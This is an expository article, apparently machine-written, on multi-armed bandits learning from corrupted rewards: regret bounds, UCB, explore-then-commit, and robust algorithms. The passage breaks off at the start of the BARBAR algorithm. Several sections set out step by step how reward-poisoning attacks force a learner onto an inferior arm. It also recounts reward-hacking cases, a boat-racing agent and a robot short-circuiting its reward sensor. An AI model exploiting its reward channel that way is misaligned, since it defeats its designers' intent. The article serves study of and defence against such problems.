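# Learning from corrupted rewards when clean feedback is limited

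## What is the learning problem, and what counts as corrupted or clean feedback?

In learning from corrupted rewards, a problem in machine learning and statistics, a learner repeatedly chooses among several options and receives a score after each choice. It tries to collect as much real value as possible, although some of the scores are false. Someone may corrupt the scores deliberately. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, give the example of click fraud, in which bots repeatedly load an advertisement without clicking on it, so that it looks unpopular and a competitor's advertisement replaces it. Scores can also be misleading without anyone intending it. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, describe a program trained on a boat-racing game that got a high score by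 circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets, but lost every race.

In many of these cases, an audit, a secure connection or a longer follow-up can reveal the true reward of a choice, but this takes extra time or money. The learner therefore has many rewards that may be corrupted and a few clean ones, and must use both as well as it can.

### The bandit and its regret

The simplest version of the problem is the stochastic multi-armed bandit, named after a row of slot machines. There are K options, or arms, and T rounds. In each round the learner picks one arm and sees a reward between 0 and 1, drawn independently from that arm's fixed distribution. The learner sees nothing about the arms it did not pick. In an example from *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019), the arms are headlines on a news site and the reward is 1 if the visitor clicks.

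Write μ(a) for the mean reward of arm a and μ* for the highest of these means. The gap of an arm is Δ(a) = μ* − μ(a). The regret after T rounds is what the learner lost by not playing the best arm throughout:

R(T) = T·μ* − [μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_T)] = Σ Δ(a)·N(a)

Here a_t is the arm the learner chooses in round t, and N(a) is the number of times it plays arm a. The second form shows that only plays of inferior arms contribute, and each adds that arm's gap to the total. Results usually concern the expected value of this quantity.

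Suppose a learner chooses between two arms for 100,000 rounds, and every reward is 0 or 1. Arm A has mean 0.6 and arm B has mean 0.5, so the gap is 0.1. A learner that always plays arm A collects about 60,000, and one that always plays arm B collects about 50,000. Always playing arm B therefore gives a regret of 10,000, which is the largest possible in this example.

### How many samples it takes

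The learner has to try both arms to find out which is better, and every trial of arm B costs 0.1. Hoeffding's inequality tells it how many trials it needs. The average of n independent rewards in [0, 1] misses the true mean by r or more with probability at most 2·exp(−2nr²). Suppose the learner samples each arm n times. If both averages land within Δ/2 of their true means, the better arm has the higher average. Setting r = Δ/2 and adding up the chances of failure for the two arms gives a total error of at most 4·exp(−nΔ²/2). To keep this below δ the learner needs

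n ≥ (2/Δ²)·ln(4/δ)

With a gap of 0.1 and a total error of 1%, this comes to 200 × 5.99, or about 1,200 samples per arm. Halving the gap quadruples the count, while cutting the error a hundredfold multiplies it by less than two. About 460 samples per arm are enough to identify which arm has the higher average, if we apply the inequality directly to the difference between the averages. The larger count also puts both averages within 0.05 of their true values, with the same 1% total error.

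One strategy is therefore to sample every arm equally often, then play the one that looks best for the rest of the run. Slivkins calls this Explore-First, and the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) uses the more common name, explore-then-commit. Setting δ = 1/T makes the expected regret from committing to the wrong arm negligible. The learner then plays arm B about 2,600 times while exploring, for a regret of about 260 out of a possible 10,000. In general, the regret from exploration is nΔ = (2/Δ)·ln(4T). This gives the standard rate of log T/Δ per inferior arm, since ruling out an arm takes about log T/Δ² samples and each sample adds Δ to the regret.

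The right n depends on the gap, which the learner does not normally know. If it must fix n in advance without knowing the gap, the bound on its loss in Slivkins grows as T^(2/3), much faster than a logarithm. It does better to alternate between the arms until it can tell from the data which is better, and then commit. Even so, Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore (2016), in *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies*, proved that for two arms with Gaussian rewards, every explore-then-commit strategy is suboptimal, whether or not the learner knows the gap. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) gives the constants for rewards of unit variance: over long runs, explore-then-commit loses at least (log T)/Δ when the gap is known and 4(log T)/Δ when it is unknown.

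The other standard strategy, upper confidence bound (UCB), never commits to one arm. It adds a margin of √(2 ln T/n) to each arm's average observed reward, where n is the number of times it has played that arm, and plays the arm with the highest sum. An arm can score high because its rewards have been good or because the learner has hardly tried it. If every arm's true mean is within its margin of its observed average, UCB can play an inferior arm only when that arm's gap is at most twice its margin, because its sum must be at least as high as the best arm's. This rearranges to n ≤ 8 ln T/Δ². *Achieving Fairness in the Stochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problem* (2019) gives the resulting bound on expected regret, 8 ln T/Δ for each inferior arm plus a small constant. For arms A and B this is about 920, which is higher than the 260 above, but UCB can be run without knowing the gap.

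Bounds of this kind are instance-dependent because they hold for given gaps. They grow without limit as the gap shrinks to zero, although a mistake between nearly equal arms adds almost no regret. Slivkins avoids this problem by splitting the arms at a threshold. Arms with gaps below the threshold add at most the threshold times T to the regret, and arms above it add at most K log T divided by the threshold. Balancing the two gives a bound of √(KT log T) for any gaps. Audibert and Bubeck later removed the logarithm, leaving a worst-case bound of order √(KT). Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, describe an instance that makes this bound tight, in which every gap equals √(K/T). For two arms and 100,000 rounds, the gap is about 0.0045 and the regret is of order 450.

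### Corruption is not noise

All of this assumes that the learner sees the true reward. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2022) instead models an attacker between the environment and the learner, so the learner observes the true reward plus whatever the attacker adds.

The bandit's rewards are already noisy, since each is 0 or 1 and never equals the mean of 0.5, but these errors cancel and the average settles on the right value. Errors from corruption may not cancel. For Everitt and colleagues, the difficulty is that the observed reward may be a biased estimate of the true one, in which case more data makes the learner more confident in a wrong value.

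Suppose that corruption lifts arm B's observed mean from 0.5 to 0.7 and leaves arm A alone.

| | True mean | Observed mean | True total over 100,000 rounds | Observed total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Arm B | 0.5 | 0.7 | 50,000 | 70,000 |

A learner that treats its observations as accurate settles on arm B and loses about 10,000. Its method works correctly, since it compares 0.6 with 0.7 and picks the larger. When the false gap is wider than the true one, the learner chooses an arm even faster than it would on clean data. A false gap of 0.2, for example, would take only about 300 samples per arm.

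### Three ways to describe the damage

Researchers limit corruption in different ways, and a guarantee proved under one description may be worthless under another.

The corruption budget C limits the total corruption, which Lykouris and colleagues measure by adding up the largest change to any arm's reward in each round. The attacker may use the budget at any time, including all of it in the first few rounds. If arm B's rewards are 0.2 too high on average throughout the run, C is about 20,000. A regret bound of order C is then uninformative, since the learner cannot lose more than 10,000.

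The contamination rate ε is the maximum share of observed rewards that can be replaced with arbitrary values. Gupta and colleagues consider the case in which each round is contaminated independently with a fixed probability, and note that for an ordinary bandit algorithm this is equivalent to shifting each mean by up to that probability. They also cite work by Kapoor and colleagues that limits the share in every initial stretch of the run, so that the attacker cannot concentrate its changes at the start. For arm B, changing zeros to ones in 20% of the observations produces the false mean of 0.7. An attacker that could not see the rewards before choosing which to change would need to overwrite 40% of them with ones, because half of those would already be ones.

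A fixed distortion puts no cap on total corruption, which grows with the number of rounds and can be large in any round. Everitt and colleagues model the distortion as a function that turns the true reward in each state of the world into an observed one. In one example, a household robot steps into the shower, short-circuits its reward sensor and reads the maximum reward for as long as it stands there. In a bandit, the equivalent is an arm whose observed mean is always off by the same amount. Everitt and colleagues considered assuming that true and observed rewards are always close, but rejected this because all their examples violate it.

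### Weak and strong attackers

How much harm a given budget can do depends on what the attacker knows when it acts. A weak attacker must set the corruption before it sees which arm the learner chooses. In the model of Lykouris and colleagues, this attacker sees the true rewards of all arms in the current round, every past choice, and the learner's current probability of choosing each arm. *Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits* (2025) uses a close variant in which the attacker knows these probabilities but not which arm is chosen, and shifts the arms' expected rewards instead of individual ones. A strong attacker sees the chosen arm and its reward before setting the corruption.

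Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits*, showed that the distinction can also be read as a difference in how corruption is measured. A strong attacker could decide how it would change each arm's reward before the learner picks an arm, then apply the change for the arm picked. In each round, the strong measure counts only the change applied, while the weak measure counts the largest change planned for any arm. If an attacker plans to raise only arm B's reward by 0.2 in each of 100 rounds, and the learner plays arm B once, total corruption is 20 by the weak measure and 0.2 by the strong measure.

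A strong attacker can therefore save its budget for the rounds where corruption does the most damage. Di and Gu (2026), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, explain why this hurts a common family of algorithms that compensate for rarely played arms by dividing each observed reward by the probability of having played that arm. If the probability is 1%, one unit of corruption moves the estimate by 100. A weak attacker has to commit before the algorithm draws an arm, and the algorithm usually draws a different one, so the large weight cancels in expectation.

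The two attackers differ only when the learner chooses arms randomly. If the learner follows a deterministic rule, an attacker that knows the rule can predict the next arm, and Liu and colleagues point out that the two measures can then be made equal.

### Which rewards the regret counts

Regret as defined above counts only true rewards, and Gupta, Rangi, Di and their co-authors all use this definition. Lykouris and colleagues instead define regret on the corrupted rewards. Under that definition, the learner that settles on arm B does very well, because arm B has the highest observed total.

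*On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems* (Ito, 2021) discusses when each definition of regret fits. Regret should be measured with the corrupted rewards if corruption changes what the learner receives, and with the true rewards if it changes only what the learner sees. For a fixed comparison arm, the two regrets differ by at most 2C, and *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Parallelizable Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (2025) likewise converts between them with an added term of order C.

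Whether regret is counted on corrupted or true rewards can matter more than anything else in a bound. The best bandit bounds that Ito reviews add a term of order √(C log T/Δ) for two arms when regret is counted on corrupted rewards, and a term of order C when it is counted on true rewards. With C at 20,000 and a gap Δ of 0.1, the first term is about 1,500 and the second is 20,000, ignoring constant factors. Gupta and colleagues found that algorithms built for fully adversarial bandits keep regret on corrupted rewards of order √T at any level of corruption, but that no algorithm can avoid regret of order C on true rewards. The adversarial algorithms achieve √T because their gains in the corrupted rounds offset their losses in the honest ones, which does not help an advertiser whose gains were fake clicks. A bound that grows with √C is therefore not necessarily better than one that is linear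 in C, because the two may count regret on different rewards.

### Clean rewards and checks

A clean reward is an observation guaranteed to equal the true reward, and a check is a request for one. Papers also call a check a verification, an audit or an acquisition. In the basic form, used by Rangi and colleagues, the learner plays an arm and may then ask for that arm's true reward in that round. To check arm B, it has to play arm B and bear the loss. The check returns a single draw, 0 or 1, rather than the arm's mean. This removes corruption but leaves the noise, so a learner relying on checks alone still needs the Hoeffding count, about 1,200 checks per arm to tell A from B with 1% error.

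Checks can be limited in two ways. The learner may have a budget of at most B checks for the whole run (this B is unrelated to arm B), or it may make as many as it likes, with each check counting against its performance. Rangi and colleagues study both. In the second case, they add the number of checks to the regret and judge the learner by the sum.

In a third arrangement, the learner acts, sees a surrogate (a signal that is easy to collect but possibly biased), and then decides whether to check the true reward. Lee and Kosorok (2026), in *The Surrogate Is Not the Reward*, have mobile health programmes in mind, where a phone records a patient's activity right after a prompt but the health outcome is harder to measure. The surrogate arrives too late to affect the action, but it can help the learner decide which rewards to check. For example, if the learner knew that corruption only turns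 zeros into ones, it could trust every observed zero and use its checks only on ones.

Choosing checks this way can bias the estimate. Of arm B's observed ones, five in seven are real, so a learner that checked only those and averaged the answers would put arm B's mean at 0.71, further from the truth than the corrupted mean of 0.7. In *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026), the surrogate is an automatic score with a different bias for each arm, and the check is a paid human audit. The paper avoids the problem by splitting each true mean into the mean score and the mean difference between audit and score. The learner sees the score every time but can learn the difference only from audits. For arm B, the two parts are 0.7 and −0.2.

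## How does corruption mislead a learner, and when can no learner recover?

Corruption does the most damage when a learner commits to a choice on little evidence. With explore-then-commit, the learner picks an arm after about 2,600 samples of each and plays it for the remaining 94,800 rounds. Suppose an attacker turns a third of arm A's ones into zeros during exploration. Arm A's observed mean falls from 0.6 to 0.4, and the learner commits to arm B. The attacker has used about 520 units of corruption and can now stop. The learner loses about 9,740 out of a possible 10,000, even though every reward after exploration is uncorrupted.

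Lykouris and colleagues found the same weakness in UCB and active arm elimination, a method that samples the arms in turn and permanently drops any arm whose average reward is clearly below another's. Both methods base most of their decisions on a short early phase. Corrupting a number of early rounds proportional to log T is enough to make active arm elimination drop the best arm.

### Attacks that cost about log T

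An attacker that can act throughout the run does even better. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) studies a strong attacker that wants the learner to play one particular inferior arm, the target, in almost every round. If arm B is the target, lowering arm A's rewards takes much less total corruption than raising arm B's, because the attacker alters rewards only when the learner plays arm A, and the learner soon stops doing so. To raise arm B's rewards, the attacker would have to alter them every time the learner played arm B, which would happen more often the better the attack worked. Raising arm B's mean by 0.2 would take a total corruption of close to 20,000.

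Rangi and colleagues give the simplest attack of this kind. The attacker reports a reward of 0 whenever the learner plays any arm other than the target, and leaves the target's rewards unchanged. They proved that this attack forces regret proportional to T on any learner whose regret on clean rewards is of order log T, while the expected corruption is only of order log T.

Under attack, the learner's observed rewards look like those of an ordinary bandit in which arm A has mean 0 and arm B has mean 0.5. Its regret guarantee holds for every bandit, including this false one, so its regret there is at most of order log T/0.5. Each play of arm A adds 0.5 to that regret, so the learner plays arm A at most order log T/0.25 times. The attacker needs at most 1 unit of corruption for each of these plays. In all other rounds the learner plays arm B, the worse arm. With K arms, the expected corruption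 is of order (K − 1)·log T/μ², where μ is the true mean of the target, the arm the attacker promotes. Promoting a target with a mean close to 0 takes a lot of corruption, because even an arm whose observed reward is always 0 looks only slightly worse.

Rangi and colleagues use a version of UCB with the margin √(8 ln t/n), where t is the current round and n is the number of times the arm has been played. Arm A's average is always 0, so its score equals its margin, which falls below 0.5 after about 370 plays. Arm B's score is almost always above 0.5, so the learner plays arm A at most about 370 times in 100,000 rounds. About 60% of those plays would have given a reward of 1, so the attacker changes about 220 rewards on average, and the learner loses more than 9,950 in expected reward.

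Distorting each reward less would require more corruption in total. If the attacker lowered arm A's mean only to 0.4, the false gap would be 0.1 instead of 0.5, and the learner would need about 25 times as many plays to reject arm A. Each play would take a third as much corruption, so the total would be about eight times higher.

The learner cannot rule out that an arm that never gives a reward really is worthless, though such an arm might look suspicious. Rangi and colleagues also analysed a less conspicuous attack that lowers each better arm's rewards by twice its estimated lead over the target. This attack also succeeds, but the attacker must act more often when the true gaps are small.

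The earlier attacks were more complicated because they were designed to change each reward by no more than necessary. An attacker that knew the true means could subtract each arm's lead over the target, plus a little extra, from that arm's rewards. Jun and colleagues' attacker does not know the means, so it estimates them from the true rewards, which the learner cannot see, and allows for error in the estimates. They designed one attack for UCB and one for ε-greedy, a rule that plays the arm with the highest average except for occasional random choices. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Shroff, 2019) then gave an attack that works against any learner with logarithmic regret, even if the attacker does not know which algorithm the learner uses.

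Liu and Shroff also simulated their attack on two arms over 100,000 rounds. It changed the rewards less in total against ε-greedy and Thompson sampling (which plays each arm with the probability that it is the best one given the data so far) than against UCB. They explain that the first two settle on an arm very quickly, while UCB may keep exploring the other. In separate experiments, the attacker altered a stored batch of 1,000 rewards before the learner's next update, as could happen on a website that updates its algorithm overnight. All the attacks succeeded, and the changes were less than 10% of the size of the original rewards for ε-greedy, 5% for Thompson sampling and 2% for UCB (measured by the square root of the summed squares).

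If rewards have no lower limit, the attacker needs less than log T total corruption. Jun and colleagues found that an attacker that knows T in advance can defeat UCB with total corruption of order √(log T). It makes every arm except its target look so bad that UCB plays each of them at most 11 times, however long the run. Zuo (2020), in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits*, also achieved this rate and proved a lower bound showing that the attack is near optimal. When rewards must stay between 0 and 1, the attacker cannot use this method because it cannot report rewards below 0.

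### Why efficient learners are cheap to attack

These attacks need little corruption because, to keep its regret low on clean rewards, the learner must stop playing arms that look bad. The attacker then has to falsify only a few observations to keep a good arm looking bad. If the learner instead split its plays equally between arms A and B for the whole run, the attacker would need about 30,000 in total corruption to replace rewards with zeros, but the learner would lose 5,000 in reward even with no attacker present.

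Bogunovic, Losalka and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, make this precise with a noiseless two-arm example. Suppose arm 1 always gives a reward of 1/4 and arm 2 always gives 1/8. A learner that guarantees regret of at most R on clean rewards can play arm 2 at most 8R times. Now suppose arm 2 really gives 3/8, making it the better arm, but an attacker always reports 1/8. The learner sees the same rewards as before, so it again plays arm 2 at most 8R times. Each false report changes the reward by 1/4, so the total corruption is at most 2R. If R is 260, 520 units of corruption are enough to cause regret of at least 12,240 over 100,000 rounds, out of a possible 12,500.

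Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024) state the general rule in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* that if a learner's regret is R without an attack, a strong attacker with a budget proportional to R can force regret proportional to T. A learner that does not know the budget C therefore cannot guarantee both logarithmic regret on clean rewards and a penalty that is only a fixed power of C. An attacker could force regret proportional to T with a budget of order log T, and any fixed power of log T is far smaller than T.

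The rule depends on the attacker seeing the learner's choice. Wang and colleagues note that a weak attacker cannot tell when a randomising learner will choose arm A, so it has to corrupt arm A in every round. For arms A and B, that takes a total corruption of more than 10,000. UCB lacks this protection because it is deterministic.

### What UCB can withstand

Rangi and colleagues also proved that a successful attack on UCB needs a total amount of corruption that grows at least in proportion to log T. Their proof uses the fact that, once t is large enough, UCB has played every arm at least log(t/2) times by round t. This holds for any sequence of observed rewards between 0 and 1, even if an attacker chose them. With two arms, the bound applies from about round 13,000. After 100,000 rounds, each arm has been played at least 11 times.

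The margin produces this minimum. Suppose UCB has played arm A fewer than log(50,000) ≈ 10.8 times by round 50,000. Arm A's margin is then above √8, or about 2.8. UCB has played arm B almost 50,000 times, so arm B's margin is about 0.04, and its average cannot exceed 1. Arm A therefore has the higher score even if all its observed rewards were 0, and UCB plays it until it reaches the minimum. With more than two arms, UCB may play others a few times first, but arm A will eventually have the highest score for the same reason.

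These forced plays limit what a small amount of corruption can do. If an attacker changes an arm's rewards by a total of c over n plays, the arm's average moves by at most c/n. When c is smaller than both log t and n, c/n is less than √(log t/n), and UCB's margin is almost three times that. The margin therefore covers the corruption as well as the noise. From this, Rangi and colleagues proved that UCB's regret grows more slowly than T if total corruption is at most log T raised to a fixed power below 1.

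The corruption the attack uses and the corruption the defence tolerates both scale with log T, but with very different constants. For arms A and B over 100,000 rounds, the theorem covers about 9 units of corruption under one choice of constants, while the attack above uses about 220. The proof also doesn't cover roughly the first 26,000 rounds, which could add as much as 2,600 to the regret.

The theorem assumes a hard limit on corruption, whereas the log T attack limits only its expected corruption. Rangi and colleagues therefore add a version for expected corruption. Its regret bound includes the term T/(log T)^(ε/2), which is sublinear but remains close to T for any realistic number of rounds. UCB's minimum exploration therefore rules out attacks that use much less than log T corruption, but it doesn't make UCB robust in practice.

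### A loss that no learner can avoid

A less efficient learner can resist these attacks better, but no learner can avoid all harm from corruption. An attacker with a budget of C can force regret of order C on any learner, even one that knows C in advance. The proof compares two environments that look the same to the learner until the attacker's budget runs out.

In the first world, arm A always pays 0.6 and arm B always pays 0.5. In the second world, the two values are swapped. Whenever the learner picks the better arm, the attacker changes the reported reward from 0.6 to 0.5. This uses 0.1 of its corruption budget C per round, so the attacker can continue for 10C rounds. During those rounds the learner sees 0.5 from both arms in both worlds, so its choices cannot depend on which world it is in.

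Let n(A) and n(B) be the expected number of times the learner plays each arm in those rounds, so n(A) + n(B) = 10C. The learner's expected loss is 0.1·n(B) in the first world and 0.1·n(A) in the second. These losses add up to C, so the learner loses at least C/2 in at least one of the worlds. The same bound holds for any gap Δ, because the attacker can keep up the deception for C/Δ rounds and each wrong choice adds Δ to the loss.

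With a budget of 1,000, for example, the attacker can hide the difference for 10,000 rounds, and the learner loses at least 500 in reward. A learner that knows the budget can calculate when the deception must end, but by then it has already lost the reward. Lykouris and colleagues sketch this argument for a gap of 1. Gupta and colleagues use arms with rewards of 0 and 1, and an attacker that swaps the two rewards with probability 1/2 in each of the first 2C rounds, so both arms look like fair coins. Their algorithm comes within a factor of K of this lower bound against weak attackers.

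Wang and colleagues proved that a strong attacker can make the loss K times larger. Suppose one of K arms always gives a reward of 1 and the rest give 0. The attacker reports 0 whenever the learner plays the good arm, which uses 1 unit of its budget C each time. The learner must therefore play the good arm more than C times before it sees a reward other than 0. Since all the arms look the same until then, on average it will have played about half of the others C times, for a loss of about KC/2. A weak attacker has to corrupt the good arm in every round, whether or not the learner plays it, so its budget runs out after C rounds.

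In both cases the learner can recover once the attacker has used up its budget, C. If C is at least Δ·T, the budget can last the entire run and the learner never recovers. For arms A and B this threshold is 10,000, which is enough to make the two arms look identical throughout the run.

### Distortions that never run out

The household robot that reads the maximum reward in the shower faces this kind of permanent error. Everitt and colleagues study it using a Markov decision process, the standard model for a learner whose actions affect the situations it faces next. The world has a finite number of states, each with a reward, and the learner chooses an action at each step. The next state may be random, but its probabilities depend only on the current state and the action. A bandit with fixed rewards is a simple case, in which choosing an arm takes the learner to that arm's state.

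Their corrupt reward Markov decision process adds a corruption function f. If a state s has true reward r(s), the learner observes

r̂(s) = f(s, r(s))

For the shower, f returns 1 whatever the true reward is. In a state without corruption, f returns the true reward. The learner knows which worlds are possible but not which one it is in. Everitt and colleagues judge a policy (a rule for choosing actions from past observations) by its worst-case regret, the highest regret it has in any possible world.

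A "no free lunch" theorem holds for this model. If every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

The proof pairs each world with a mirror image. The mirror world has true rewards r′(s) = 1 − r(s) and the corruption function f′(s, x) = f(s, 1 − x). The two changes cancel in what the learner sees:

f′(s, r′(s)) = f(s, 1 − (1 − r(s))) = f(s, r(s))

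The learner therefore behaves identically in both worlds. Let G be its expected true total over T steps in the original world. In the mirror world it collects T − G, because each true reward x has become 1 − x. Now let M and m be the highest and lowest expected totals that any policy can achieve in the original world. The worst policy there is the best one in the mirror world, where it collects T − m. The learner's regrets are

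Original world: M − G

Mirror world: (T − m) − (T − G) = G − m

These add up to M − m, so at least one is (M − m)/2 or more. The theorem follows by choosing the original world to maximize M − m, since that maximum is the largest regret any policy can have.

Here is the pair for the earlier case, in which corruption lifts arm B's observed mean to 0.7. We treat the means as fixed rewards.

| | Arm A | Arm B | Better arm |
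|---|---|---|---|
| Observed reward in both worlds | 0.6 | 0.7 | |
| True reward, original world | 0.6 | 0.5 | A |
| True reward, mirror world | 0.4 | 0.5 | B |

A learner that always plays arm B loses 10,000 in the original world and nothing in the mirror world. Always playing arm A has the opposite result, and choosing an arm by coin toss every round loses 5,000 in both. When any corruption function is possible, no learner with two arms can do better than the coin toss in the worst case.

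Everitt and colleagues do not find the theorem surprising, because allowing every corruption function removes any connection between observed and true rewards. In their example, a robot avoids the shower because its reward there may be false and bakes cakes instead, but the baking reward could equally be the false one. The theorem shows that some assumption about corruption is necessary, but not how strong it must be.

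### Why knowing about corruption is not enough

A natural response to corrupted rewards is to build a learner that expects corruption and reasons about it. Everitt and colleagues considered a Bayesian agent that starts with a probability for each possible world, updates these probabilities as it observes rewards, and chooses actions to maximise expected true reward. They compared it with an agent that maximises observed reward.

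Several assumptions also make the problem much easier. Only a limited number of states can be corrupt, and the agent can reach any state from any other and stay in any state. High true rewards are common among the states that might be corrupt. For instance, at least half of these states must have a true reward of 0.5 or more, and at least a tenth must have 0.9 or more. Even so, both agents have close to the highest possible regret for some sets of possible worlds. In the worst case, their average loss per step approaches 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt.

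Suppose there are ten such states, with observed rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0, and the agent knows that at most two are corrupt. After visiting them all, it settles in one, say the state with an observed reward of 1.0. But in one possible world, that state is really worth 0.1, and the state with an observed reward of 0.1 is really worth 1.0. Only two states are corrupt in that world, and the true rewards are as plentiful as the assumptions require. In that world, the agent loses 0.9 per step for as long as it runs.

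The same construction works for nearly any preference. If the agent chose the state showing 0.7 instead, that state could be the one worth 0.1. The argument holds for a Bayesian agent as long as, in some possible world, the agent strictly prefers one state after seeing them all. Everitt and colleagues note that almost all starting probabilities meet this condition, although some very uniform ones may not.

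Bayesian updating does not help because the agent gets no further evidence. It observes a state's reward only while in that state, and it sees the same number each time. Its starting probabilities determine which state it chooses, and no later observation can show that they were wrong.

The theorem concerns the worst possible world, so the agent could still do well on average. If the two corrupt states were equally likely to be any of the ten, the state it chose would be uncorrupted four times out of five. But when corruption raises rewards, an agent that seeks high rewards is likely to end up in a corrupt state, which is how the boat circling in the lagoon found its false reward.

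The worst case also depends on the agent always choosing a single state. In the world described above, an agent that chose among the ten states at random would average 0.55 and lose 0.45 per step, half the worst-case loss. Everitt and colleagues build on this idea with quantilisation, which chooses at random among states with high observed rewards. This limits the damage when good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones, but it does not reveal which states are corrupt.

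### Three reasons for choosing the wrong arm

A learner may choose arm B because it has too few samples. With 50 clean rewards from each arm, arm B has the higher average about one time in six. This error doesn't come from corruption, and more clean rewards would correct it.

A poor algorithm can make a learner fail even when it could collect enough data to succeed. The explore-then-commit learner at the start of this section had 94,800 rounds of true rewards ahead of it. A few hundred more plays of arm A early in those rounds would have exposed its error if it had relied on the new rewards alone, but it never made those plays. The learner needs a different rule for choosing arms or for weighing old rewards against new ones, since collecting more rewards from arm B would not help.

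The best arm may also not be identifiable. A quantity is identifiable if the distribution of the learner's observations determines it, so that unlimited data would reveal it. In the mirrored pair above, the observed rewards are 0.6 and 0.7 in both worlds but the best arm is different, so no algorithm can tell which arm is best, however large the sample.

The log T attack causes a different failure depending on whether the attacker's total corruption has a hard limit. If the limit were 220, a learner given this limit could play each arm 10,000 times, with a regret of 1,000. The attacker could then narrow the observed gap by at most 0.022, and the learner would almost certainly find arm A. In that case, UCB's loss of nearly 10,000 is a failure of the algorithm. But the attack as Rangi and colleagues define it has no limit. The attacker reports 0 every time the learner plays arm A, and the total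 corruption is about 220 only because UCB plays arm A so few times. If the learner kept playing it, the total would grow and every observed reward from arm A would still be 0, exactly as if the arm were worthless. The best arm is then not identifiable, so a better algorithm would not find it either.

To choose correctly in that situation, the learner needs an assumption that rules out one of the worlds, or an observation that the same corruption does not affect. Everitt and colleagues provide such observations by letting the agent learn about a state's reward from other states. A clean reward is a more direct source of this information. Because rewards are fixed in the mirrored pair, one clean check of arm A would return either 0.6 or 0.4 and show which arm is better.

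## How well can a learner do when the total corruption is limited?

A learner can find the best arm without any clean rewards if the total corruption C is small compared with ΔT. An attacker can still force any learner to lose reward of order C. How close an algorithm comes to this minimum loss depends mostly on whether it knows C and whether the attacker sees its choices.

### Wider intervals when the learner knows C

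In the attack on explore-then-commit, 520 units of corruption over 2,600 plays of each arm made the learner lose 9,740. A learner that knew the corruption was limited to 520 units could have sampled each arm 10,400 times instead. The corruption could then shift the difference between the two averages by at most 520/10,400 = 0.05, which is half the gap, and noise would almost never offset the other half. The learner would lose 1,040.

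When the total corruption is at most C, sampling each arm 2C/Δ times ensures that corruption shifts its average reward by at most half the gap Δ. If that is also enough plays to average out the noise, the learner loses 2C whatever the gap is, because each play of the inferior arm loses Δ.

The learner does not normally know the gap, so Lykouris and colleagues adapt active arm elimination, which can work out from the data when to stop. The learner keeps an interval around each arm's average, with half-width

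w = √(log(2KT/δ)/n) + C/n

where n is the number of plays of that arm. The square root covers the noise. C/n covers the corruption, since C units spread over n plays cannot move the average further than that. The learner plays the remaining arms in turn and drops an arm when its whole interval lies below another arm's. With probability 1 − δ every interval contains the true mean, so the learner never drops the best arm.

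The algorithm eliminates an inferior arm by the time w falls below Δ/4. This happens once the noise and corruption parts of w are both below Δ/8, which takes 64·log(2KT/δ)/Δ² plays for the noise and 8C/Δ plays for the corruption. Multiplying by Δ gives a loss of order log(KT/δ)/Δ from noise and at most 8C from corruption. Lykouris and colleagues stated their bound with C/Δ for each arm, but remarked that the Δ could be removed from this term. Wang and colleagues proved the sharper version, in which total regret is of order Σ log T/Δ(a) + KC, where the sum is over the inferior arms.

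This method depends on a good value for C. If the real corruption is higher than the learner's value, an attacker may make the learner drop the best arm permanently, and the regret can then grow in proportion to T. If the value is too high, the learner plays the worse arm more often than it needs to. For arms A and B, a learner that plans for C = 2,000 with the 2C/Δ rule plays each arm 40,000 times and loses 4,000 in reward, even if nobody attacks.

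### Slower layers when C is unknown

To avoid losing reward by guarding against corruption that never happens, Lykouris and colleagues run two copies of active arm elimination, each with its own averages. The fast copy uses ordinary confidence intervals, and the slow copy uses slightly wider ones. In each round, the learner uses the slow copy with probability 1/C and the fast copy otherwise. When the slow copy drops an arm, the fast copy drops it too, but arms dropped by the fast copy are not removed from the slow one. If the fast copy has no arms left, the learner plays any arm that the slow copy still has.

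A weak attacker must set the corruption before the learner randomly picks which copy to use. Each unit of corruption therefore reaches the slow copy with probability 1/C, so a budget of C delivers about one unit to it on average. Lykouris and colleagues proved that, with probability 1 − δ, the slow copy receives at most ln(1/δ) + 3 units while it is exploring. For δ = 1% this is about 7.6, however large C is. The slightly wider intervals are enough to cover this much corruption.

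Using the probability 1/C requires the learner to know C. A learner that doesn't know C can run about log₂ T layers, picking layer ℓ with probability 2^(−ℓ) and giving the leftover probability to layer 1. Every layer with 2^ℓ ≥ C receives at most about one unit of corruption, and the learner does not need to know which layers these are. Faster layers may wrongly drop the best arm, but when a slower layer rejects an inferior arm, the learner also removes that arm from every faster layer.

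With 100,000 rounds there are about 17 layers. If C is 32, the fastest safe layer is layer 5, which the learner uses about once in 32 rounds. If this layer needs 1,200 samples of each arm to reject arm B, collecting them takes 76,800 rounds. The learner could lose nearly 7,700 if the faster layers are wrong for all that time. A learner that knew C would need only about 540 more samples of each arm than it would without corruption, which would add 54 to its loss.

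The regret bound shows the same weakness. In expectation it is of order

Σ (KC + log T)·log(KT)/Δ(a)

so each unit of corruption can cost K/Δ(a) for every inferior arm, plus logarithmic factors. The layers meet little corruption because the learner rarely uses them, but this also makes them slow to correct the others.

### BARBAR

Gupta and colleagues removed the gap from the corruption term with an algorithm called BARBAR, short for "Bad Arms get Recourse". It needs to know T but not C. It works in epochs and gives every arm an estimated gap, which starts at 1. In epoch m the learner does the following:

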